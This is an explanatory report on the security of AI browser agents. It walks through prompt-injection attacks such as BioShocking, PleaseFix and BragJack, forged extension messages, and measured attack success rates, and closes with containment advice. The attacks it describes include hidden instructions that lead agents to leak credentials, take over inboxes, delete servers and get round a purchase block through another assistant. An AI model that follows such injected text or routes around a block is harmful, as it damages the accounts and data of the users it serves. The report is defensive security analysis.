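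Imitation pages may be easier or harder to attack than live ones, so as a partial check the researchers put hostile text into saved copies of real pages. BrowserOS leaked data in 40% to 100% of those runs. They also tested five detectors that scan pages for injections. One, WebSentinel, missed almost none of the hostile pages but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site. Another, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages.

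Wang and colleagues propose a defence called SOPGuard, which asks the user before data crosses between origins. Such a check can't catch every leak, because an agent can also leak private data to a public part of the same site, as *SPIDES* (2026) points out.

### BioShocking

Some of the most alarming demonstrations come from firms that sell protection against such attacks. One is LayerX, whose software lets employers restrict what AI browsers and extensions can do, according to Akamai, the internet infrastructure company that has acquired it. LayerX's commercial interest doesn't invalidate its tests, but it gives the firm a reason to publicise attacks that worked and say less about those that failed.

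LayerX tested an attack it named BioShocking on six products, and all six failed to stop it. The user opened the attacker's page and asked the agent to solve a puzzle there. The page presented the task as a game in which the ordinary rules didn't apply, then led the agent to the user's private work account on GitHub, where the user was signed in. The agent copied login credentials for another computer from a test file that LayerX had put in the account, and gave them to the attacker.

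The responses varied, as Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported on June 24, relying on LayerX's account:

| Product | LayerX reported the problem | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | October 30, 2025 | OpenAI fixed it |
| Perplexity Comet | October 20, 2025 | Perplexity closed the report without acting |
| Fellou, Genspark and Sigma | October 30, 2025 | No response |
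| Claude in Chrome | January 26, 2026 | Anthropic's patch failed |

LayerX does not give a success rate, so its test shows that the attack was possible on six products but not how often it would work. The attack also required the user to ask an agent to play a game on an unfamiliar site, which is a less common request than summarising an inbox.

### PleaseFix

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, used more ordinary requests. Its research group, Zenity Labs, first disclosed the attacks it calls PleaseFix on March 3, 2026, with Comet as the main example. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026) reports that the group presented a wider set at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, covering browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity.

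In the Atlas demonstrations, the user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A hostile comment under the post diverted Atlas to the attacker's site. The agent then went to WhatsApp, where the user was signed in, and sent phishing messages to every contact. In a second version, it went to Amazon, filled the cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

Atlas would not press Amazon's final purchase button. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes this as a limit in the browser's code, unlike the other defences, which relied on a model's judgment. Zenity spent a couple of days trying to get past it and failed. But the limit didn't cover orders placed through Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, and Rufus placed the order when Atlas asked it to.

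Zenity argues that such attacks bring back cross-site request forgery and get around the defenses websites have built against it. Many sites put a secret token in their forms and reject any request without it. A hostile page can't read the token, but an agent under its control can open the real site and submit the real form, which includes the token.

OpenAI received the report on January 11, 2026, and on February 17 it acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". It issued no patch. Zenity accepts that there was no single bug to fix, because the agent's purpose is to read content and act on it. Atlas closed four days after the Black Hat presentation.

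An attacker who hijacks an agent with access to a user's email can also reach the user's other accounts. In the attack described in Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the user asked Claude to summarise their latest emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. The attack stole the inbox and shared every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker. The attacker also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, because those services sent login or recovery messages to the same inbox. The user didn't need to be signed in to all of them when the attack began.

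The attacker would still have access to the shared Drive files after a change of Google password, so a user who discovered the attack would also have to find and undo the sharing.

Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic on December 27, 2025, and January 12, 2026. The first report ended with the status "informative", and HackerOne, the platform that handled the submissions, closed the second as a duplicate. Anthropic then said the second was ineligible for its disclosure programme. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the flaws in Claude in Chrome and Atlas as unpatched when Zenity published the details in August.

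In the Google Drive attack, the user approved a plan that included access to Drive, though the plan looked reasonable and the user had no idea what it would allow. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a summary that ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration, therefore overstates its case by claiming "zero human intervention" for all of the attacks.

The other demonstrations reached beyond websites. In Comet, the user asked the agent to accept a calendar invitation, and hidden instructions in the invitation led it to read files on the user's computer and send them to the attacker. The agent could also use the 1Password extension if the user had left it unlocked, which let Zenity take over the whole password vault and lock the user out. Perplexity then blocked the agent's access to local files with a fixed rule. Zenity got around the rule twice and reported both bypasses. A fixed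 rule is a stronger defence than a model's judgment, but it still has to cover every route to the files.

Agents could also reach programs that accept connections only from the user's own computer, such as database tools and coding environments. Developers often trust these programs because outsiders can't normally contact them, but a browser on the same machine can. Through them, Zenity took full control of the computer using either Comet or Gemini in Chrome. With Edge, it corrupted an entire database. Google and Microsoft had tried to block their agents from opening local pages, but Zenity bypassed those blocks. It reported the attacks to all three browser makers.

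Some attacks could take effect during a later task. Zenity needed one click, by the user or the agent, to plant false entries in the browsing history, which the agent later treated as facts about the user. Because of these entries, Gemini deleted live servers from the user's Amazon cloud account, Edge leaked the browsing history, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private GitHub repository. The false entries stay until the user clears the history, so closing the hostile page does not end the attack.

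## How often do attacks succeed against current agents?

Zenity and LayerX showed that an attacker can hijack several widely used browser agents, but a demonstration has to work only once. Measuring how often attacks succeed takes many attempts under the same conditions, and changing those conditions can greatly change the result. Anthropic's published attack success rates for its browser agents range from 0% to 31.5%, depending on the model, the safeguards and the attacks.

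### What a success rate counts

Some attack success rates count attempts and others count scenarios. A scenario is one task with one attack goal, such as summarising an inbox while a hostile email tries to have the messages forwarded. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the testing report published with the model) describes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Without added safeguards, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios (8.5%). The attempt rate is a better guide to whether a single hostile page will work, while the scenario rate is a better guide to what an attacker can do by trying again.

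Attackers in these tests also differ in skill. In a fixed test, the developer replays a list of known attacks, which makes it easy to compare models. Anthropic warns that such lists can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist every attack on the list but fail against a new one. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the model responds, as in the SOPBench runs, where a second model revised the instructions after each failure. In some tests, which fall between the two, testers developed attacks against an older model and then tried them unchanged on newer ones.

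A developer can measure how often attacks succeed against the model alone or against the whole product, with its detectors and blocks switched on. The product's rate reflects the risk to users, but comparing it with the model's rate shows how much protection depends on the safeguards.

Finally, some attacks never reach the model because the agent finishes its task without opening the hostile page. If a tester plants 100 attacks, the agent reads 60, and 6 succeed, the success rate is 6% of the attacks planted or 10% of those read. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* counts only the attacks the agent read. The older Opus 4.5 happened to read fewer attacks than newer models did, so counting every planted attack would have made it look safer than it was. For the browser tests in its system cards, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always encounters the attack.

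### Training, probes and action classifiers

Claude's training is the first defence in the earlier example, where a user asks for draft replies and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward mail. Anthropic keeps a library of injections collected from automated attackers, monitoring of real use, and outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. When a new attack gets past a current model, Anthropic adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards. Claude may therefore recognise the instruction in the email and ignore it, but this training helps least against attacks unlike any in the library.

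A probe also scans the email before Claude acts on it. Probes are detectors that look for likely injections in whatever a tool returns, such as the text of a page. If a probe finds one, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if needed, check with the user. Claude still decides what to do next, so a persuasive enough email could succeed despite the warning.

The last check comes when Claude proposes an action. A separate model, the action classifier, compares the action with the user's original request and blocks it if the two don't match. Forwarding mail to a stranger is not part of drafting replies, so the classifier should block it even if the email has fooled Claude. Anthropic calls the combination of probes and classifier "auto mode" because it also lets the agent act without asking the user to approve each step.

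Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently, because the probes examine incoming content and the classifier examines outgoing actions. The design is sensible, but both could fail together when the attacker wants something close to what the user asked for. If a user tells an agent to pay an invoice and a hostile page supplies the wrong account number, the classifier may allow the payment because it matches the request. The probes may also be no more likely to flag the false number than the real one.

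Probes have had mixed results on their own. On Anthropic's current browser test, the probes available in November 2025 lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Newer probes did better in a coding test, cutting the rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. For browser use, the system cards compare the model alone with the full auto mode, so they don't show how much each layer contributes. Neither setup matches Claude Cowork with auto mode off, because Cowork always runs the probes.

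### Anthropic's results and its changes of test

Anthropic's first figures date from August 2025, when it began a pilot of its Chrome extension. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without mitigations and 11.2% of the time with them. In November, Anthropic published results from tests with an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The company said even a rate of about 1% was a meaningful risk.

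By August 2026, no attack in this test succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5, even without the probes and classifier. Anthropic could no longer use the test to tell which of the three was safest or whether a new safeguard helped, so it switched to one with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

| Published | Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
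| August 2025 | Pilot of the Chrome extension | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026 | The same test, before its retirement | Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 | 0% | – |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (probes only) |
| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |
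| August 2026 | Stronger attacks from red-teamers | Fable 5 | – | 0.3% |

The table combines results from two different tests, so the fall from 23.6% to zero isn't a single trend. Opus 4.5, with the best safeguards of November 2025, scored 1.4% on the old test and 16.7% on the new one, about twelve times as much. Anthropic also changed its grading method and the model's thinking settings between the tests, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the 1.4% figure was a poor guide in November to how well the same product would withstand skilled attackers. Comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 5 on the new test gives much better evidence of progress, because both models faced the same kind of attack.

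The system card for Opus 5 breaks down the browser results by model. These are the rates with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts:

| Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
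| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to fool. Mythos models are Anthropic's most powerful, but without safeguards, attacks succeeded about 30 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5. Longer thinking doesn't reliably help either. It raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test but lowered it from 17.4% to 7.0% in a coding test.

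In September 2026, Anthropic published results from a similar browser test, with 110 scenarios, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, and with auto mode on, none did. Its predecessor, Fable 5, was the only model tested that failed with auto mode on, in one of 1,100 attempts.

Of the 29 successful browser attacks on Fable 5.1, 20 occurred in attempts where an older model, Opus 4.8, took over. This fallback happens when Anthropic's misuse classifiers detect a request that seems to concern hacking or biology. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of the browser attempts, and about one in six of those attempts succeeded, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 handled the whole attempt. The sessions that triggered the fallback may have differed in other ways, but a user who chooses Fable 5.1 can still be exposed to the older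 model's weaknesses.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September results for Fable describe version 5.1.

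### Gray Swan's comparison, and what OpenAI and Google publish

Anthropic wrote and ran its own browser tests. To compare results across companies, its system cards use a benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that holds public competitions in hijacking AI agents. Britain's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and several model developers helped build the benchmark. The attacks are designed to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making payments. They cover coding, the use of software tools, and computer use, in which the agent works through a graphical interface. Computer use is the closest of the three to a browser agent's work.

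The benchmark's main score is the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. In the 1,130-attack version that Anthropic reported for Opus 5, that chance was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, it was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A single attempt succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5.

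Gray Swan then enlarged the benchmark to 1,804 attacks. Anthropic reported in September that the chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts on the new version was 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result outside Anthropic, at 9.2%, and most other companies' models were between 24% and 53%. The figure for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, apparently mainly because the attacks had changed, though the newer figure also includes answers from fallback models. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable in computer use, where attacks had a 4.1% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero in tool use.

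Claude had no safeguards specific to prompt injection in these tests. Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have included such safeguards, so the gap between companies is probably not due to extra protection around Claude. The gap may partly reflect which models participants in the original competitions attacked, since attackers tailor their attacks to the model they are trying to break. In September, Anthropic stopped reporting results for models that had been targets in the competitions.

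When VentureBeat compared the three companies' disclosures in early 2026, OpenAI and Google had published much less than Anthropic. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2's scores on prompt injection benchmarks but didn't separate coding from computer use or show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its earlier models but didn't give absolute attack success rates. Anthropic's models were the most resistant in Gray Swan's tests, though a buyer who compared only the headlines could conclude otherwise because Anthropic disclosed more.

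### From one attempt to many

Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5 with probes and the classifier, but even a rate this low can add up over repeated attacks. If each attack had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attacks would be 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26%. With 1,000 attacks, it would be about 95%.

Attack attempts in these tests were far from independent. The 29 successful attempts against Fable 5.1 in the browser test fell in only ten of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one success. VentureBeat gives a more extreme example from Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a computer-use test without safeguards, an attacker had a 17.8% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once within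 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have reached that level by the eighth attempt.

Repeating the same attack therefore succeeds less often than the simple calculation suggests, but trying different attacks succeeds nearly as often as it predicts. In the larger Gray Swan benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 5 had a 0.4% chance of success, which would compound to about 5.8% over 15 independent attempts. The measured figure was 4.8%.

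This clustering is more dangerous when one attack reaches many people. The Fable 5.1 system card gives the example of a hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each copy had an independent 0.3% chance of success, about three users would lose data. But the users have the same model and the same safeguards, so the email might fail against nearly all of them or work against a large share. An average success rate of 0.3% could therefore mean that each attack harms a few users or that a rare attack harms many.

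Anthropic points out that its tests favour the attacker in some respects. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what product and task they will face, and repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed. But an attacker targeting a widely sold browser extension can buy a subscription and practise on their own account before sending anything to a victim.

A success rate also counts an attack that makes an agent visit a useless page the same as one that deletes a company's servers. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and rated all of them low in severity, but that doesn't limit the damage a future attack could do. The damage depends on which accounts and files the agent can reach, and training the model better doesn't change that.

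These tests also don't measure how often people meet hostile pages in ordinary browsing. Some attacks do occur outside laboratories, since Anthropic's training library includes ones found by monitoring real use, but the company doesn't say how many. Security researchers testing Claude Cowork carried out the attack that VentureBeat cites as proof that "real-world attacks" are already happening. A user's risk depends on how many hostile pages the agent reads, how likely each one is to work, and how much harm it would do, but the published success rates measure only how likely an attack is to work.

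### Is the problem nearly solved?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate against Opus 5 was zero with auto mode and 3.7% without it. The article also cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Even if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could be above zero. When no attack succeeds in a series of independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate at about three divided by the number of trials. That gives 0.23% for 1,290 attempts, but successes cluster by scenario, so it is safer to count the 129 scenarios, which gives 2.3%. The true rate could be higher than that because attackers look for whatever the test left out, so their attacks aren't a random sample.

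The outside demonstrations of 2026 are consistent with Anthropic's result of zero successful attacks, because they tested different things. Zenity and LayerX had both reported their attacks on Claude in Chrome by late January, before Opus 4.6 came out and months before Opus 5 with auto mode in the browser. Anthropic's test used a different set of attacks, so it doesn't show whether the ones Zenity and LayerX reported now fail.

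The attack on Cowork that VentureBeat describes is equally old. PromptArmor, a security firm, hid instructions in a file in a folder that the user had connected to Cowork, and stole confidential files with no approval from the user. The attack worked with a Claude Haiku model and with Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The stolen data left through Anthropic's own service address, which Cowork's network restrictions allowed. Because the attack came through a local file, even a perfect score on tests that use web pages would not have shown that Cowork could resist it.

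In SOPBench, roughly two-thirds of the runs on Comet and Atlas had leaks. These results are harder to dismiss because they date from June 2026 and involve much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Comet. Neither browser had Anthropic's auto mode. Anthropic measured its low rates on a newer model combined with its own probes and classifier, so those rates may not apply to another company's browser that uses a Claude model.

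Four Signals' *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), an item in a technology news digest of August 31, points to security research on breaking auto mode with Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The research is relevant to current browser safeguards because Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism to approve actions, but a method that works against a coding agent may not work in a browser.

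Anthropic's coding tests give the best reason to doubt low measured success rates. They used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. On 40 coding scenarios, an older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model and scenarios. Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 card that probes reduced this to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

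Anthropic considers this attacker unrealistically strong, because Gray Swan trained it on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. The coding test also left out the action classifier, which might have stopped many of the attacks. The browser test that produced the zero for Fable 5.1 was much less demanding, because its attacks came from earlier testing against Opus 4.7 and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. The zero is good evidence that the current safeguards stop attacks that worked on earlier models, but much weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who has time to practise on the product itself.

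## What goes wrong when the agent works in the user's own browser?

An in-browser agent can use the user's login sessions, so anyone who can give it instructions can act in the user's accounts. Those instructions can come from a hostile page, or from another extension the user has installed if the agent mistakes the extension's messages for the user's.

### How an extension agent is built

A browser extension is a small program that adds functions to a browser. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) examined seven extension agents and two open-source browsers with built-in agents. Most had the same three parts: a task panel where the user types a request, a background script that sends the request to the model and carries out the model's decisions, and content scripts that run inside web pages, where they read text and click buttons on the background script's instructions.

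The agent in BrowserOS, one of the two browsers, is an extension. Suppose a user asks it to email a summary of a news article. The task panel sends the request to the background script as a message. A content script in the article's tab sends the article's text to the background script, which passes the request and the text to the model. The model writes the summary, and another content script, in the Gmail tab, fills in the email and sends it.

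These parts run in separate processes, which can't read each other's memory. Chrome has given each website its own process since 2018, a design called site isolation. If an attacker uses a bug to take over the process that displays their page, they still can't read the bank's page in the next tab. The background script and task panel also have a process of their own. Content scripts have to share a process with the page they work on, so the browser gives them fewer powers, mainly sending messages and reading the extension's stored data.

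### What the permissions expose

An extension has to declare the permissions it wants, and the browser warns the user about the broadest ones. A general-purpose agent usually needs access to all sites, because its maker can't know in advance where the user will send it. These are the main permissions an agent might request:

| Permission | What it allows | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Tabs | Seeing the address and title of every open tab | What the user is reading, including search terms and document names |
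| Access to all sites | Reading and changing pages on any website | Everything the user can see while signed in |
| Scripting | Running the extension's own scripts in those pages | Page contents, forms and actions in the user's accounts |
| Cookies | Reading and changing the cookies of those sites | The login sessions themselves |

With the cookies permission, an attacker who takes over the extension's own code could copy a login cookie and use the account from another computer, even after the user has closed the browser. An attacker who merely misleads the model is usually limited to the actions that the extension offers the model, such as clicking and typing.

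Scripting also makes a successful prompt injection more harmful. As in cross-site scripting, a script that an agent runs inside a bank's page can have the same access as the bank's own code. The script can read parts of the page that aren't visible on screen and send requests to the bank with the user's cookies. This is why Roesner and Kohlbrenner singled out scripting in Claude for Chrome.

### Forged messages inside the extension

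Lee and colleagues tested what an attacker could do after taking over the process that displays a hostile page. In an ordinary browser, site isolation would confine the attacker to that site, and reaching another would take a second bug. With an agent present, the first bug was enough, because the compromised process could send messages that appeared to come from the agent's content script.

The researchers used these messages to send requests in the user's name to the background script, and the agent carried out those requests on other websites. They also used the messages to read the agent's stored data. Every product was vulnerable to at least one of these attacks.

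| Product | What a forged request could do | What the attacker could read from storage |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobrowser | Read pages, open addresses, click, type, use chat history | API key, chat history |
| Eko | Read pages, open addresses, click, type | API key, chat history |
| BrowserOS | Read pages, open addresses, click, type, use chat history | API key |
| Magical | Read pages, open addresses | Name, email address |
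| Bardeen | Read pages, open addresses | Name, email address |
| HARPA AI | Read pages, use chat history | API key, chat history |
| Vibe | Read pages, use chat history | API key |
| Sider | Read pages | API key, email address, chat history |
| WebPilot | Nothing | API key, chat history |

An API key is a secret code that lets software use a model provider's service, often at the key owner's expense. WebPilot resisted the forged requests because it only reads and summarises certain pages. In one demonstration, BrowserOS revealed the abstract of a paper submitted to a test copy of HotCRP, a site that academic conferences use for submissions. In another, Nanobrowser sent a phishing email from the victim's Gmail account, using the victim's chat history to make it convincing.

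The developers had assumed that messages inside the product came only from its trusted parts. HARPA AI, for example, kept its data in storage that content scripts couldn't open directly, but sent it to them on request. Sider let content scripts read the API key just to check whether a model was available. Lee and colleagues recommend that the background script check the origin of every request. The browser records that origin itself, so a compromised page can't falsify it. They also recommend giving content scripts only harmless data, such as the user's choice of colour theme.

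These attacks need a bug in the browser, and the researchers used known bugs in an old version, Chromium 130. An up-to-date browser would have fixes for those bugs, but new ones keep appearing. Between January 2023 and December 2025, every two months on average, developers disclosed at least one Chrome flaw that let an attacker run code in a page's process. Trail of Bits found that many AI browsers were weeks or months behind on such fixes.

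BrowserOS changed its design after Lee and colleagues reported the problem, but the change made this attack easier. A small server on the user's computer now receives requests from the task panel, and a hostile page could send the server forged requests without exploiting any browser bug.

Checking the origin of a request doesn't stop indirect prompt injection, because the request does come from the user. To defend against it, Lee and colleagues added a guardrail to BrowserOS and Nanobrowser. The guardrail combines an action classifier with a rule that keeps web content away from the component that plans the task. The share of injections that succeeded fell from 89% to zero on BrowserOS and from 52% to zero on Nanobrowser.

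The test was fairly easy, since each injection was meant only to make the agent open a web address. The researchers had adapted the attacks to the agents' existing defences but not to the new guardrail. BrowserOS completed 14% of its ordinary tasks with the guardrail, compared with 20% without it. That is nearly a third fewer tasks, though the paper calls it a "modest 6% decrease".

### Agents built into the browser

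An extension's maker can use only the functions that the browser offers to extensions, while a company that makes both the browser and the agent can change the browser's code to put fixed limits on the agent. OpenAI did this to stop Atlas from pressing Amazon's purchase button, and Google does it to restrict which origins Chrome's agent can use.

The same company can also give its agent powers that no extension has. Chrome's Gemini panel could read local files, take screenshots, and use the camera and microphone. The panel displayed a page from Google's Gemini website. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an extension could insert its own code into that page.

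Chrome deliberately lets extensions change the Gemini site in an ordinary tab, where doing so gives them no special powers. In the Gemini panel, however, code inserted by an extension gained access to the user's files, camera and microphone. The user only had to click the Gemini button for this to happen. Unit 42 reported the flaw to Google on October 23, 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026.

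### BragJack

Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, found similar weaknesses in four more products, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (September 16, 2026). Forever Security calls these weaknesses and the Chrome flaw BragJack. Each product accepted commands from a trusted page on its provider's website. A malicious extension could take over that page and send commands as if it were the provider. The extension needed two common permissions that ad blockers also use, one to change web pages and one to change network traffic.

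The table shows what Forever Security said the extension could do in each product. A CVE number is a public identifier for a security flaw.

| Product | What the extension gained | CVE and fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | CVE-2026-0628, fixed in version 143.0.7499.192 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile and history | No CVE | $7,000 |
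| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | CVE-2026-55945, fixed in version 150.0.4078.48 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | No CVE | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | No CVE | $600 |

The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The researchers considered Comet the worst case because its agent had broad powers. Nobody had reported real attacks that used these flaws, and an attacker would first have to get an extension into the victim's browser. Forever Security is the only source for the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

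Forever Security and Microsoft describe the Edge flaw differently. According to Forever Security, the extension could control the agent without a click but couldn't read local files. Microsoft's advisory (2026), which credits Weizman, describes a timing flaw that could disclose the contents of files if the user tapped twice on deceptive or invisible parts of a form. It rates the severity at 4.2. The advisory doesn't mention an AI agent, so an administrator who read only that would have no reason to connect the flaw with Copilot.

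LayerX found a related flaw in Claude's Chrome extension in May 2026. CyberScoop reported that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could plant instructions for Claude. According to CyberInsider, Claude's extension trusted every script running on claude.ai without checking whether Anthropic or another extension had put it there.

The origin check that Lee and colleagues recommend works when the trusted sender is the extension's own task panel, because web pages and other extensions normally can't alter that panel. The check is much weaker when the trusted sender is a website, because another extension can insert a script into the page. Messages from a script inserted into claude.ai can appear to come from claude.ai, so checking the site's name doesn't reveal who wrote them.

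The damage can also spread beyond the browser. In November 2026, Weizman showed this in *ThisBash Escape* with an extension that used the victim's Claude account to control a desktop agent, which could be on another computer.

### Malicious extensions that pose as AI assistants

Attackers get malicious extensions into many browsers. In March 2026, Microsoft described a group of extensions that imitated AI assistants and had been installed about 900,000 times. Microsoft's security software found signs of them in more than 20,000 organisations. The extensions came from the Chrome Web Store, Google's official shop, and also worked in Edge.

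They recorded the addresses of nearly all the pages a user visited, including internal company sites, along with parts of conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They regularly sent this data to the attackers. Users could turn the collection off, but later updates turned it back on.

These extensions spied on users and did not hijack an agent, but they had the access to the browser that an attack like BragJack requires. In some cases, Microsoft saw AI browsers download the extensions without the user's explicit approval. An agent that can install software might therefore install the extension that later attacks it.

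### Containing an in-browser agent

Installing updates quickly is the simplest protection against flaws such as BragJack. But Chrome users waited about ten weeks for Google's fix after Unit 42 reported the problem, and an organisation that tracks flaws by CVE number would have missed three of the five BragJack findings. Updates also don't reduce the agent's ordinary access to accounts. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) argues that vendors can fix software bugs, but no patch affects the authority an agent has while it works.

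Restricting which other extensions are installed addresses BragJack more directly. Microsoft advises organisations to list and restrict their browser extensions. An administrator can allow only approved extensions, and Chrome's management settings can also block extensions on chosen websites. Blocking other extensions on the agent provider's site should make attacks like BragJack harder.

Reviewing permissions alone is unlikely to catch a malicious extension, because BragJack needed only permissions that ad blockers use and the LayerX attack needed none. An extension can also become malicious after approval. Unit 42 has seen attackers buy or hijack legitimate extensions and send harmful updates to existing users. An administrator therefore has to keep checking approved extensions, and even a perfect list of them does not protect the agent from malicious instructions in a web page or an email.

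Administrators can also switch the extension off for the whole organisation or limit the agent to approved domains. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a restrictive list for organisations that handle sensitive data, so that Claude can work only in approved tools. The extension is off by default in organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. If an owner turns it on, Claude still can't open any site until the owner allows particular sites or changes the default.

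A list of approved domains stops an agent from visiting an attacker's website, but attackers can put text on approved sites too. If a company allows its webmail, anyone can send the agent a hostile email, and the agent can use the same webmail to send private data out. GitHub and Slack have the same weakness. A list limited to an internal site that only a few employees can edit would be much safer, but the agent would be useful for fewer tasks.

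For individual users, a separate browser profile is often the most practical limit. A profile has its own cookies, history, saved passwords and extensions. A user can create one for the agent, sign in only to the accounts it needs and install no other extensions. This protects the accounts in the user's everyday profile from most hijacks of the agent and keeps that profile's extensions from tampering with the agent's pages. Anthropic recommends using a profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking, healthcare and government services.

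Both profiles still run on the same computer under the same user. A separate profile wouldn't have stopped the BragJack attacks on Chrome and Comet from reading local files if the malicious extension had been in the agent's profile. It also doesn't separate data that the provider stores in the user's account, such as conversations that the user can open on other devices.

The largest security gap is the accounts that stay signed in. aicentral's *open sesame* points out that Comet, Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Codex extension all put the agent inside the user's signed-in sessions. Hiding the passwords from the model doesn't close this gap.

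Anthropic also advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage finances, process medical information or access work accounts with sensitive company data. Users who follow this advice have much less to lose, but they give up many of the tasks for which a signed-in agent is most useful.

The user therefore has to choose accounts carefully, especially email accounts. Suppose someone creates a profile for booking travel and signs in to an airline and their main email account, so that the agent can find confirmation messages. An attacker could then use the inbox to take over other accounts, as Zenity did with Claude in Chrome, even though the profile has only two logins. A separate email address used only for travel would expose much less.

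Signing out after each task also helps, because a login session can otherwise last for weeks and leave the airline account exposed during unrelated tasks. It doesn't protect the account during the booking itself, when the agent is signed in and may be reading pages written by strangers.

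## What goes wrong when the browser runs in a provider's cloud?

Several of the worst attacks on in-browser agents depended on what else was on the user's computer. Zenity used Comet to read local files and to reach programs that accept connections only from the same machine, and BragJack needed a malicious extension in the user's browser. By default, a cloud-hosted browser starts without the user's files, extensions or existing logins and runs on a different network, so a hijacked agent can't open a database on the user's laptop or the settings page of the office printer.

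Users can give some of this access back. The agent Grok Bot runs on servers operated by the software company Cursor, but it can also run commands on the user's own computer through its desktop app. It asks before each command by default, and xAI's *Grok Bot security* recommends turning the feature off unless a bot has a specific reason to work on local files. A user can also send the cloud computer's web traffic through their own desktop, which helps with websites that block data centres. That route blocks private network addresses unless the user's organisation has allowed them.

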